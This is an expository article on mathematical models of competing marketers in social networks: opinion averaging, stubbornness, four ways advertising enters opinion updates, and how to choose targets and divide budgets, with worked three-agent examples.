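# Competing Marketers in Social Networks: Opinion Dynamics and the Effect of Advertising

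## Agents, neighbours and marketers

People take many of their opinions from those around them, and some from organisations that pay to change their minds. A family of mathematical models, most of them published since 2006 by economists and control engineers, combines both influences. In these models, the members of a social network, such as consumers or voters, keep shifting their opinions towards those of their friends, while rival outsiders, such as firms, political parties or propagandists, spend money to shift the same opinions in their own favour. Researchers use the models to work out where opinions end up and how much the rivals spend.

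Members of the network are agents, and outsiders promoting a product or a political candidate to them are marketers. Only marketers plan. Agents follow a fixed rule, so they do not discount a message because somebody paid for it or pretend to be undecided in the hope of a better offer. Real customers presumably do both at times. This simplification reduces the number of players from thousands to a handful, and without it the game would rarely have an explicit solution.

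An agent's opinion, x, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the agent favours marketer 1. Marketer 2 gets the remainder, 1 − x. An opinion of 0.7 can represent a 70% chance of buying from marketer 1, or 70% of the agent's purchases. This convention cannot represent someone who has heard of neither product. Bimpikis, Ozdaglar and Yildiz add a third option, the status quo, for such people in *Competitive Targeted Advertising over Networks*.

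### Repeated averaging

The network consists of the agents and a table of influence weights, W, which records how much weight each agent gives each opinion when updating its own. Each row contains one agent's weights, which add up to 1. Lever (2012), in *Strategic spending in voting competitions with social networks*, describes the row as a unit of attention that a voter divides among neighbours and self. Two agents need not give each other equal weight. For example, a celebrity may strongly influence followers who have no influence in return.

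A network of three agents is enough to show how this works:

| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agent 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Agent 1 splits its attention equally between itself and agent 2 and ignores agent 3. Agent 3 mostly listens to itself.

Under the simplest updating rule, each agent replaces its opinion in every round with a weighted average of the opinions it listens to. This is written x(k+1) = Wx(k), where x(k) is the list of opinions after round k and W is the matrix of weights. The social psychologist John French proposed a special case in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave the general form in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to pool their probability estimates. The rule is usually named after DeGroot.

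Suppose that agent 1 starts out entirely in favour of marketer 1 and the other two entirely in favour of marketer 2, so that the opinions are (1, 0, 0). After one round agent 1 has come down to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while agent 2 has moved up to 0.2 and agent 3 to 0.1. Further rounds close the gap quickly:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
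| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Long run | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A state in which all agents hold the same opinion is a consensus. We can find it without running the rounds by finding a weighted average of the three opinions that a round of updating leaves unchanged. If the weights are p1, p2 and p3, they must satisfy pW = p. The third column of the table gives p3 = 0.3p2 + 0.6p3, so p3 is three quarters of p2. The first column gives p1 = 0.5p1 + 0.2p2 + 0.1p3, so p1 is 0.55 of p2. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are (11, 20, 15)/46, or roughly 0.24, 0.43 and 0.33. This average never changes and all three opinions end up equal, so they must settle at its starting value, which is 11/46, or about 0.24, for starting opinions (1, 0, 0).

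If agent 2 had been the only supporter at the start, the group would have settled at 0.43. French devised his model to find this number, which he wanted as a measure of a person's "social power" over a group. It is also useful to a marketer, but for a campaign of limited length the relevant number is a related one, the agent's influence power.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives the conditions under which averaging leads to consensus. If every agent keeps some weight on its own current opinion, opinions always settle. They settle on a consensus from every starting point if and only if at least one agent can reach all the others through some chain of influence. The three-agent network meets this condition because agent 3, which does not influence agent 1 directly, reaches it through agent 2. Two communities that never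 listen to each other do not meet it, and each will generally settle on its own opinion. If agents put no weight on their own opinions, opinions may never settle, as when two agents start with different opinions and each repeatedly adopts the other's last one.

Many of the marketing models use a continuous-time version, which the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced in the 1960s. Opinions change continuously rather than in rounds, according to dx/dt = −Lx. The matrix L, called the Laplacian, holds the same information as W; for the three-agent network it is the identity matrix minus W. Each agent's opinion moves towards each neighbour's at a speed equal to the influence weight times the gap between the two opinions. From (1, 0, 0), agent 1's opinion initially falls at a rate of 0.5, while those of agents 2 and 3 rise at rates of 0.2 and 0.1. The long-run weights and the consensus of 0.24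 are the same as before. The two people who swapped opinions for ever now converge to the midpoint between their opinions. Continuous time suits marketing because a campaign can act at one moment and conversation can then run for as long as the modeller likes.

### Stubbornness

These models produce too much agreement. In almost any connected network, all the agents end up with the same opinion. Abelson, who had proved part of that result, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided communities that sociologists kept finding.

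Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, supplied what has become the standard answer. In their model the circumstances that gave a person a first opinion do not go away when the discussion starts. Each agent therefore keeps some weight, its stubbornness, on its own first opinion, whatever its neighbours say. If everyone has the same stubbornness s, the rule becomes

x(k+1) = (1 − s)Wx(k) + s x(0).

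With s = 0 this is DeGroot's rule, and with s = 1 nobody ever moves. In between, opinions settle at s(I − (1 − s)W)⁻¹x(0), where I is the identity matrix. For the three-agent network starting from (1, 0, 0), the formula gives:

| Stubbornness | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

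The third row can be checked by hand. Agent 1 gives a weight of a tenth to its initial opinion, 1, and the rest to the average of 0.35 and 0.21. The result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.35, so its opinion stays the same. A stubbornness of a tenth therefore keeps agent 1's opinion well apart from the other two permanently. At a hundredth, the disagreement remains, but a survey would hardly detect it.

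A connected group remains in disagreement only if at least two stubborn agents have different first opinions. If agent 1 has a stubbornness of 0.1 and the others have none, everyone's opinion ends up at 1, because agent 1 keeps influencing the others and they have no attachment to their own first opinions. Agent 1 therefore has far more influence on the outcome than its long-run weight of 0.24 would suggest.

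Acemoglu, Como, Fagnani and Ozdaglar (2010) studied the extreme case, in which some agents never update their opinions and the rest meet at random. When the immovable agents hold different opinions, the others never reach consensus, and their opinions keep fluctuating. The paper suggests that the immovable agents might be political parties or media outlets. Taylor, a contemporary of Abelson, had already added mass media to the continuous-time model as sources with fixed opinions, with a constant for how strongly each source influences each person. These sources are similar to marketers, except that they have no budget and make no choices.

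### What a marketer wants

A marketer decides how much advertising to aim at each agent. This amount is the spending, a, and the unit cost, λ, is what that marketer pays per unit. In some models, advertising changes opinions once, at the moment of the campaign. In others, messages keep arriving indefinitely.

Varma, Morărescu and colleagues (2020), in *Marketing resource allocation in duopolies over social networks*, give each marketer a total budget and a cap on spending per agent. A marketer's payoff is its revenue minus its advertising cost, and its revenue is proportional to how far opinion across the network favours it at a set time after the campaign. Suppose each of the three agents brings in one unit of revenue, split between the marketers according to the agent's opinion, and all three opinions have settled at 0.24. Marketer 1 then takes in 0.72 and marketer 2 takes in 2.28, before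 subtracting their advertising costs.

Other papers give marketers different goals. In Lever's model, the marketers are rival campaigns that care only about the probability of winning the vote and place no value on unspent money. Bimpikis and colleagues have firms maximise average brand awareness in the long run, on the grounds that firms can measure awareness more easily than they can trace sales to an advertisement.

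Whatever a marketer's goal, the return on its spending depends on what its rivals do, so its best plan depends on theirs. In game theory, a marketer's best response is the spending plan that best achieves its goal, given what its rivals spend. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each marketer, in which each plan is a best response to the others, so no marketer can gain by changing its own plan alone.

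For an example, take a single agent worth one unit of revenue, let its opinion split in proportion to spending, x = a1/(a1 + a2), and let advertising cost both marketers 1 per unit:

- Marketer 1's best response to a rival spending a2 (anything between 0 and 1) is a1 = √a2 − a2, and marketer 2's is the mirror image.
- The two best responses meet where both spend 1/4, so the opinion is 1/2 and each marketer keeps 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

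An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the players. If both spent only 0.01, the opinion would still be 1/2 and each would make a profit of 0.49. But the best response to a rival spending 0.01 is to spend 0.09, which wins nine tenths of the agent's opinion and leaves a profit of 0.81, so an agreement to spend so little would not last without some means of enforcing it.

### Where the models came from

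The marketing research on this subject is older than most of the network research. In *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, Friedman (1958), who worked at M&M's Candies, treated the division of an advertising budget among areas and media as a game between competitors. Bimpikis and colleagues group these models with Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide fixed forces among several battlefields. Varma and colleagues cite Friedman as assuming a homogeneous public, which is slightly unfair because sales areas can differ in how much they buy. However, areas in such a model don't influence each other, so winning a customer in one place has no effect on customers elsewhere.

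The consensus models described how neighbours affect each other's opinions, but until much later they did not include competing marketers. In 2001 Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson asked how a single firm should market to customers who influence one another. Five years later, *Competing for Customers in a Social Network*, by Dubey, Garg and De Meyer, introduced rival firms. In their model, customers weigh the direct effect of marketing against what their neighbours buy. The equation has the same form as Friedkin and Johnsen's, with the effect of advertising in place of the initial opinion.

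In one of the paper's examples, five customers stand in a line and four firms compete for them. The middle customer is worth nothing to any firm as a buyer, yet at equilibrium all four spend money on that customer, because that customer influences the neighbours on either side. They spend only about a twentieth of what the leading firms each spend on the customer at the end of the line, since customers in this example give their neighbours a weight of one tenth.

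Lever Guzmán (2010), in *Strategic Spending in Voting Competitions with Social Networks*, combined the advertising contest with DeGroot's model. Two campaigns with fixed budgets spend first, and voters then average their opinions over the network before they vote. If voters talk for long enough, the campaigns spend their money on influential voters, whereas in earlier theories of campaign spending they spent it on the voters most likely to decide the result.

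In the model of Bimpikis and colleagues (2016), firms keep advertising while people talk. In each period an agent hears from either a peer or the firms, and its opinion is the share of messages received so far that favour each brand. Initial opinions lose their influence over time, and the agents never reach consensus. The status-quo option also means that one firm's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss, and for some networks this produces equilibria in which two identical firms concentrate on different people.

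The model of Varma and colleagues, which first appeared in 2018, is closer to Lever's in its timing, with the campaign coming before the conversation. However, it models conversation in continuous time and counts marketers' spending as a cost. The same group later modelled repeated campaigns in *Allocating marketing resources over social networks* (Varma, Lasaulce and colleagues, 2020). Opinions keep changing between campaigns, so each campaign starts from the opinions left by the previous one and the conversation since.

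## How advertising enters the opinion update

In most models of rival marketers, agents average their neighbours' opinions, with or without some stubbornness. The models differ in where advertising enters the formula, and there are four main options. Whatever the network, this choice determines, among other things, whether a campaign has a lasting effect and whether one marketer's gain is always the other's loss. The examples below reuse the three-agent network, in which the long-run weights of agents 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.24, 0.43 and 0.33.

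### A jump at campaign time

In the model of Varma and colleagues, a campaign happens in an instant. If marketer 1 spends a1 on an agent whose opinion is x, and marketer 2 spends a2 on the same agent, the opinion jumps to

(x + a1)/(1 + a1 + a2).

Afterwards the agents go back to averaging, according to dx/dt = −Lx. The jump rule is also a weighted average, in which the agent's old opinion has weight 1, marketer 1's position (an opinion of 1) has weight a1, and marketer 2's position (an opinion of 0) has weight a2. One unit of spending therefore has the same weight as the agent's old opinion.

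If neither marketer spends anything, the opinion stays at x. If both spend heavily, the new opinion depends almost entirely on the ratio of their spending. For example, if marketer 1 spends 30 units and marketer 2 spends 10, an agent who started at 0.9 ends at 0.75 and one who started at 0.1 ends at 0.73. The rule also treats the two marketers alike, since swapping their names and their spending only turns x into 1 − x.

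One unit of advertising from marketer 1, with none from marketer 2, moves an agent's opinion halfway to 1. An opinion of 0.5 rises to 1.5/2 = 0.75, and an opinion of 0.9 rises to 1.9/2 = 0.95. A second unit in the same campaign closes only a third of the remaining distance, taking the first agent from 0.75 to about 0.83, so returns diminish starting with the second unit.

A rival's spending can increase the effect of a marketer's own spending. If marketer 2 spends nothing on an agent with opinion 0.9, a unit from marketer 1 raises that opinion by only 0.05. If marketer 2 spends a unit on the agent, the opinion falls to 0.45 when marketer 1 spends nothing and to 0.63 when marketer 1 also spends a unit, so marketer 1's unit makes a difference of 0.18. For an agent with opinion 0.1, the rival's unit instead reduces the effect of marketer 1's unit from 0.45 to 0.32.

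Varma and colleagues describe the jump as a Bayesian update and cite *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems*, by Martins (2007). Martins's rule is not the same, though. His agents watch what a neighbour chooses and multiply their odds by a fixed factor. An agent who thinks that neighbours pick the better option 75% of the time multiplies its odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The jump rule instead adds a1 to one side of the odds and a2 to the other, so that x to 1 − x becomes x + a1 to 1 − x + a2. The two rules agree for an undecided agent and disagree badly for a hostile one:

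| Opinion before | After one unit under the jump rule | After tripling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The two rules also differ when an agent hears from both sides. In Martins's model, an agent at 0.9 stays there after one message for each side, but under the jump rule, one unit of advertising from each marketer lowers the same agent to 0.63. The jump rule therefore implies that competing advertising makes committed customers more moderate, and that a rival's most loyal customers are the easiest to move. Both are strong assumptions about people, and neither follows from Bayes' theorem alone.

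Another Bayesian reading fits the formula exactly. Suppose an agent's belief is a Beta distribution, the standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion, with a total weight of 1 and a mean of x. If the agent counts each unit of advertising as one observation, its new mean is (x + a1)/(1 + a1 + a2). But this agent would start the next campaign with a weight of 1 + a1 + a2, whereas the jump rule resets the weight to 1 every time. Under the jump rule, two campaigns of one unit each move an agent from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.88, if it talks to nobody in between, while a single campaign of two units moves it only to 0.83. A consistent Bayesian would end at 0.83 in both cases.

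Conversation spreads the effect of advertising. If all three agents start with an opinion of 0.5 and marketer 1 spends one unit on agent 2, that agent's opinion jumps to 0.75 and the group later settles at 0.61.

### A stream of messages

Bimpikis and colleagues have no separate campaign. In each period every agent receives one message, with probability α from a neighbour and otherwise from the marketers. A neighbour mentions a brand with a probability equal to that neighbour's own awareness of it. When the message comes from the marketers, a contest success function gives the chance that it favours marketer 1:

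h(a1, a2) = a1^s/(a1^s + a2^s + δ).

Swapping a1 and a2 gives the chance for marketer 2. The exponent s controls how sharply success responds to spending and is unrelated to stubbornness. The constant δ, which is above 0 and at most 1, keeps the sum of the two chances below 1. The remainder is the probability of a third message, which favours the status quo. Bimpikis and colleagues suggest that this message could represent either an established brand that spreads its advertising evenly over everyone or forgetting.

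When s = δ = 1 and two marketers each spend half a unit on an agent, each gets a quarter of the marketers' messages and the status quo gets half. If marketer 1 doubles its spending, its share rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Of that 0.15 gain, 0.05 comes from marketer 2 and 0.10 from the status quo. If both marketers double their spending, each one's share rises to a third.

The jump rule contains the same function with s = δ = 1. If an agent who hears the status-quo message keeps its old opinion x, its expected opinion after one message is the chance of a message from marketer 1, a1/(1 + a1 + a2), plus x times the chance of no change, 1/(1 + a1 + a2). The sum, (x + a1)/(1 + a1 + a2), is the jump rule. This rule assigns the unpersuaded remainder to the agent's old opinion, while the other model assigns it to a third party.

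Returns depend on s. For a marketer with no rival and δ = 1, successive quarter-units of spending on one agent win these additional shares of the messages:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| s = 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

When s is above 1, a small amount of advertising has little effect, and returns rise before they fall. This is why identical firms may choose to target different customers.

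Since awareness is a share of all the messages so far, the first message replaces the agent's starting opinion. When they arrive, the second message makes up half of the agent's awareness and the hundredth makes up a hundredth. Starting opinions still affect the early messages from neighbours, but their influence fades as more messages arrive. In the long run, each agent's awareness equals α times its neighbours' average plus 1 − α times h. This is Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, with the marketers' messages in place of the starting opinion and 1 − α in place of stubbornness.

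Agents in this model do not send messages to themselves, so the three-agent example needs its diagonal weights removed and the others scaled up. With α = 0.5 and s = δ = 1, a marketer who spends one unit on agent 2 and faces no competition ends with an awareness of 0.16, 0.33 and 0.14 among agents 1, 2 and 3, and the rest goes to the status quo.

### Marketers as nodes with fixed opinions

A third approach puts the marketers inside the network as immovable agents, like those of Acemoglu and colleagues, except that the marketers choose whom to talk to. In *Graph structure based Heuristics for Optimal Targeting in Social Networks*, Bini, Frasca and colleagues (2021) give one marketer a permanent opinion of +1 and the other −1 (1 and 0 on the scale used here). Each marketer has links to some of the agents, who count it as one more neighbour in every round.

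"Competing Marketers in Social Networks" solves the case in which every agent listens equally to every other. If marketer 1 has p links, marketer 2 has q and no agent has links to both, the average opinion settles at p/(p + q), whatever the agents' initial opinions. Against a rival with one link, marketer 1's first three links raise the average from 0 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. Returns diminish in other networks too, because the objective is submodular, meaning that adding a link to a set of links never gains more than adding it to a subset of them. But if the rival has no links, a single link eventually wins the whole network, whatever its size.

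Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, allow any number of marketers and let them divide their budgets as finely as they like. With two marketers at 1 and 0, an agent's opinion after each round is

(n + a1)/(1 + a1 + a2),

where n is the weighted average of the opinions the agent listens to, its own included. This is the jump rule with n in place of x, applied in every round instead of once.

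Suppose marketer 1 keeps one unit of advertising on agent 2 and marketer 2 keeps one on agent 3. The opinions of agents 1, 2 and 3 settle at 0.82, 0.82 and 0.24, with an average of 0.63. Neither marketer targets agent 1, but it ends up with the same opinion as agent 2 because it listens to no one else. If marketer 1 adds a second unit on agent 2, the average rises only to 0.69.

If marketer 2 drops out, everyone's opinion eventually moves to 1, even if marketer 1 spends only a hundredth of a unit. At that budget, the group would need about 160 rounds to move halfway there. Models that measure marketers' success by long-run opinion, as both of these do, leave out this delay, so they make a small unopposed budget look much more powerful than it would be in a campaign with an end date.

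### A push added to every round

Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, keep Friedkin and Johnsen's conversation as it is and add a term for the marketers:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + d + Bu(k).

Here A is (I − Θ)W, where the diagonal matrix Θ holds each agent's stubbornness, and d is Θx(0), the pull of the initial opinions. The vector u(k) gives the strength of each marketer's push in round k, with negative values pushing opinions down. Each column of B records how strongly one marketer's push affects each agent. A marketer chooses the strength of its push but cannot change its column, so it resembles a broadcaster with a given audience more than an advertiser who targets individuals.

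In the three-agent network, one of Gentil and Bhaya's examples, marketer 1's push reaches agent 1 at full strength, agent 2 at half and agent 3 at a fifth. If everyone starts at 0.5, a single push of 0.2 moves the opinions to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.54. Without stubbornness, the group then settles at 0.60. If every agent has a stubbornness of 0.1, the average falls back toward 0.5, reaching about 0.54 after ten more rounds and 0.51 after twenty.

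Gentil and Bhaya prove that the network fails to damp such pushes exactly when it contains a group of non-stubborn agents who listen only to one another. In a well-connected network, almost any stubbornness is therefore enough to erase the effect of a single push.

The formula does not keep opinions between 0 and 1. With a stubbornness of 0.1, repeating the push of 0.2 in every round would raise all three opinions above 1.4, which has no meaning as a market share. The marketers' costs discourage this, because each marketer's cost is the squared distance between the next round's opinions and its own goal, plus a multiple of the square of its push.

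*The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025) argues that models of the Friedkin–Johnsen type often miss the link between exposure to messages and changes of opinion, so it models the spread of messages in a separate layer. An adversary releases a message from a chosen point in the range of opinions, a defender responds with another, and opinions change after both messages have spread. In the four forms above, by contrast, an advertisement reaches its intended audience, and only its influence spreads further.

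### What each form implies

| | Jump | Message stream | Fixed nodes | Added push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect once spending stops | Yes | No, but it fades slowly | Yes | Only without enough stubbornness |
| First opinions forgotten | Only under heavy spending | Yes | Yes, if the links last | Not if agents are stubborn |
| Diminishing effect on opinion | Yes | From the start if s ≤ 1 | Yes | No, but costs rise faster |
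| Zero-sum, leaving costs aside | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Whether a campaign has a permanent effect depends at least as much on how agents respond to each other's opinions as on the advertising. Jumps and fixed nodes have a permanent effect because the agents around them aren't stubborn. In the example with two fixed marketers, if both removed their links after opinions had settled, the agents would reach a consensus of 0.63 and stay there. If the agents were somewhat attached to their opinions from before the campaign, the effect of either kind of advertising would wear off. But if advertising changes the opinion an agent is stubborn about, as in the model of Dubey and colleagues, stubbornness preserves the effect.

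The message stream includes the status quo but no stubborn agents. When the advertising ends, the status quo takes over slowly, because each new message counts for less than the one before. If α were 0.5 and all agents were equally aware of a brand when its advertising stopped after 100 periods, their awareness would not halve until about period 400.

In the message-stream and fixed-node models, a firm that enters a market late eventually catches up with an established rival if it matches the rival's spending on every agent. Under the jump rule, the established firm keeps part of its lead because an agent's existing opinion counts as much as one unit of advertising.

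In the jump and fixed-node models, opinions of the two marketers are x and 1 − x, so one marketer can gain market share only if the other loses it. Their profits also depend on what they spend, and Varma and colleagues note that each campaign in their model is strictly zero-sum only if advertising costs nothing. In Gentil and Bhaya's model, both marketers can benefit from the same change in opinion. If one wants everybody at 1 and the other wants everybody at 0.8, a push from 0.5 to 0.7 helps both.

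### Why linear returns favour a single target

Chasparis and Shamma (2012), in *Control of Preferences in Social Networks*, analysed the case where the effect of advertising on an agent does not diminish. Each agent averages its neighbours' inclination to buy with the effect of advertising. In their leading example, this effect equals the amount by which one firm outspends the other on that agent, so a firm that spends 3 against 2 gets the effect of one unit and its rival gets none. In every period, a firm without competition does best to spend its entire budget on one person.

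Suppose each unit of advertising raises its target's opinion by 0.25, no matter how many units came before. In the three-agent network without stubbornness, a unit aimed at agent 1 then adds 0.06 to the final consensus, compared with 0.11 for agent 2 and 0.08 for agent 3. Because agent 2 always gives the highest return, a marketer does best by spending the whole budget there.

Under the jump rule, the return on agent 2 falls as more is spent on it, and at some point additional money has more effect on another agent. If all three agents start at 0.5 and there is no rival, the best way to divide a budget of one unit among agents 1, 2 and 3 is roughly 0.14, 0.53 and 0.33. The group then settles at 0.63, compared with 0.61 if agent 2 receives the whole budget.

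The firm chooses that one person based on how open each agent is to advertising, how much the agent costs to reach, and how far the agent's opinion spreads through the network. Chasparis and Shamma assume that the firm can spend its whole budget on one person. If it can't, it spends the maximum on the best target and moves on to the next. In *Space-time budget allocation policy design for viral marketing* (2020), where a single marketer runs several campaigns, the best spending on each agent is also either nothing or the maximum.

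This extreme concentration results from the model's linearity. A small change to the costs would remove it, such as charging firms for the square of their spending, an option Chasparis and Shamma mention. If costs were equal for all three agents and the budget were large enough not to limit spending, a firm would then divide its spending in proportion to the returns, with 24% going to agent 1, 43% to agent 2 and 33% to agent 3.

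## Which agents are worth paying to reach

The return on advertising to an agent depends on how much the money changes that agent's opinion and how much other agents' opinions change as a result. If the rival has already committed to a plan, the marketer can calculate each agent's value from the network, compare it with the cost of advertising, and divide its budget accordingly.

### Influence power

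In the model of Varma and colleagues, agents talk for a time T after the campaign, and the marketers' revenue depends on opinions at the end. The equation dx/dt = −Lx has the solution x(T) = exp(−LT)x(0), where x(0) is the list of opinions just after the campaign and exp(−LT) is the matrix exponential, I − LT + (LT)²/2 − … . The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the change in agent i's final opinion per unit change in agent j's opinion after the campaign. Adding up column j gives agent j's effect on the whole network, which is its influence power. For all agents at once, this is

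ρ = 1ᵀexp(−LT),

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones. For the three-agent network, with L = I − W, the values are:

| T | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| Long run | 0.72 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

At T = 0 the agents haven't talked yet, so each influences only its own opinion. In the long run, influence power is three times the weights (11, 20, 15)/46 that determine the consensus. Every row adds up to 3, the number of agents, because if all opinions rise by the same amount, averaging preserves the rise. Differences between agents can be much larger in other networks. In a 15-agent example from Varma and colleagues, influence power at T = 10 ranges from 0.27 to 2.30.

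The time horizon can change which agent is the best target. Suppose eight fans listen only to a celebrity, the celebrity listens only to an adviser, and the adviser listens to nobody. Each fan's opinion moves towards the celebrity's at a rate equal to the gap between them, and the celebrity's opinion moves towards the adviser's at a rate equal to half the gap between them.

| T | Celebrity | Adviser |
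|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

A party that advertises shortly before an election should spend its money on the celebrity. If it advertises long before the vote, it should spend the money on the adviser instead, because by election day the celebrity will have drifted back to the adviser's opinion, and the fans will have followed.

*Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics* (2018) approaches the same problem by computer search. The search repeatedly swaps one of the marketer's targets for another voter and keeps the swap if it raises expected support at a given time T. The paper also considers a marketer who can change targets while the voters are still talking.

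### Absorption centrality

In the message-stream model of Bimpikis and colleagues, advertising never stops, so there is no T. Let E be the table of influence weights without the diagonal, and let h be the list of chances that a message from the marketers favours marketer 1. Long-run awareness satisfies x = αEx + (1 − α)h, which gives x = (1 − α)(I − αE)⁻¹h. Adding up over the agents, total awareness is (1 − α) times the sum of each agent's h multiplied by its absorption centrality,

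c = 1ᵀ(I − αE)⁻¹.

This formula counts visits by a random walk that traces a message back to its source. At each agent, the walk moves to a neighbour with probability α, if the message came from that neighbour, and stops with probability 1 − α, if it came from the marketers. Since (I − αE)⁻¹ = I + αE + α²E² + …, its entry in row j and column i is the expected number of visits to agent i by a walk that starts at agent j. An agent's absorption centrality is therefore the expected total number of visits it receives when one walk starts at each agent.

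Bimpikis and colleagues instead describe a single walk that starts at a random agent other than i, which can't be quite right. When α = 0.5, a walk makes two visits on average, counting its starting point, so no agent's centrality could exceed two. But the centralities in the three-agent network are 1.72, 2.52 and 1.76. Multiplying them by (1 − α)/3 gives 0.29, 0.42 and 0.29, the shares of all messages that originally entered the network through each agent.

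The parameter α has a similar role to the horizon T. When α is close to 0, agents learn about brands almost entirely from the marketers, and every agent has a centrality close to 1. As α rises, messages pass through more agents and the differences in centrality grow.

Bimpikis and colleagues extend the formula to agents who ignore some messages about a brand. If agent 2 ignored half of these messages, its value to the marketer would fall from 2.52 to 1.10, while the values of agents 1 and 3 would fall only to 1.39 and 1.33. Agent 2, the most central agent, would become the worst target because it would take in less advertising and pass less on.

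### Dividing the budget

Under the jump rule, an agent with influence power ρ contributes ρ(x + a1)/(1 + a1 + a2) to marketer 1's revenue, if each agent is worth one unit. An extra unit of advertising adds revenue at the rate

ρ(1 − x + a2)/(1 + a1 + a2)².

This rate falls as a1 rises. The marketer should keep spending on the agent until the rate equals the price of advertising, which is the unit cost λ1 plus a further amount μ that reflects the limited budget. Solving for a1 gives the best response:

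a1 = √(ρ(1 − x + a2)/(λ1 + μ)) − 1 − a2.

If the result is negative, the marketer spends nothing on the agent. If it exceeds the cap on spending per agent, the marketer spends the cap.

To find μ, the marketer first tries μ = 0. If the resulting plan is affordable, the budget doesn't matter and μ stays at 0. Otherwise the marketer raises μ until total spending equals the budget. For example, suppose all three agents start at 0.5, with no rival, a long horizon and λ1 = 0.1. At μ = 0, the formula gives 0.89, 1.55 and 1.21, or about 3.7 units in total. With a budget of one unit, μ rises to 0.18 and the agents receive 0.14, 0.53 and 0.33, as given earlier. A slightly larger budget would then increase profit by 0.18 per extra unit.

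The marketer can calculate √(λ1 + μ) directly if it knows which agents will receive money and none has reached the cap. This value equals the sum of √(ρ(1 − x + a2)) over those agents, divided by the total of the budget and the sum of 1 + a2 over the same agents. To identify these agents, the marketer ranks everyone by the return on the first bit of advertising, ρ(1 − x + a2)/(1 + a2)², and adds agents from the top until the next one's return is below the price, λ1 + μ. In the example, a budget below about 0.15 goes entirely to agent 2. Agent 3 also receives money above that level, and agent 1 does above about 0.52.

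A rival's spending changes the division. If marketer 2 advertises only to agent 2, marketer 1's best way to spend one unit is:

| Rival's spending on agent 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

Marketer 1 spends slightly more on agent 2 when competition for that agent is moderate, because the returns diminish more slowly. If the competition is heavy, marketer 1 spends almost nothing on agent 2 and shifts the money to the other two agents.

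The same pattern is stronger for loyal customers. For an agent with an opinion of 0.9 and an influence power of 1, and with λ1 + μ equal to 0.1, marketer 1 should spend nothing if the rival spends nothing. Its best response rises to 1.6 when the rival spends 2.4, then falls to zero when the rival spends 8.

Whether a marketer should spend more on opponents or on undecided agents depends on how people respond to advertising. Under the jump rule, if the rival spends the same on two equally influential agents, marketer 1 should spend more on the one who likes it less. *Targeted Allocation of Marketing Resource in Networks Based on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) instead uses a rule that multiplies the effect of marketer 1's spending by the agent's initial opinion, x, and the effect of marketer 2's by 1 − x. With equal budgets, each marketer's equilibrium spending on an agent is proportional to x(1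 − x) times the agent's long-run weight, so an undecided agent (x = 0.5) receives almost three times as much as an equally influential agent at 0.1 or 0.9.

### The gain from targeting

Varma and colleagues compare the best response with an equal split of the budget, as in a television campaign. They call the proportional increase in profit the gain of targeting. Their simulation has 100 agents, all with an initial opinion of 0.5. Leaders have an influence power of C, and the other agents have an influence power of 1. Each marketer has a budget of 10 and a unit cost of 0.1, and the rival spends 0.1 on each agent.

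The gain grows with C, and for moderate values of C it is largest at an intermediate number of leaders. When C = 10 and the marketer can spend as much as it likes on one agent, these settings give:

| Leaders among 100 agents | Gain of targeting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 50 | 6% |

A single leader accounts for only a small part of total influence, and the returns from spending on that leader diminish quickly. With 50 leaders, an equal split among all agents already gives half of the money to leaders.

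The simulation assigns influence powers directly instead of deriving them from a network. With ten leaders they add up to 190, although the formula for ρ would make them add up to 100. Scaling them down hardly changes the percentages. A more important limitation is that the rival keeps spending equally on everyone. The gain therefore measures the advantage of being the only marketer who targets, not whether targeting helps or hurts the rivals jointly.

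### When the most central agent is not the most important

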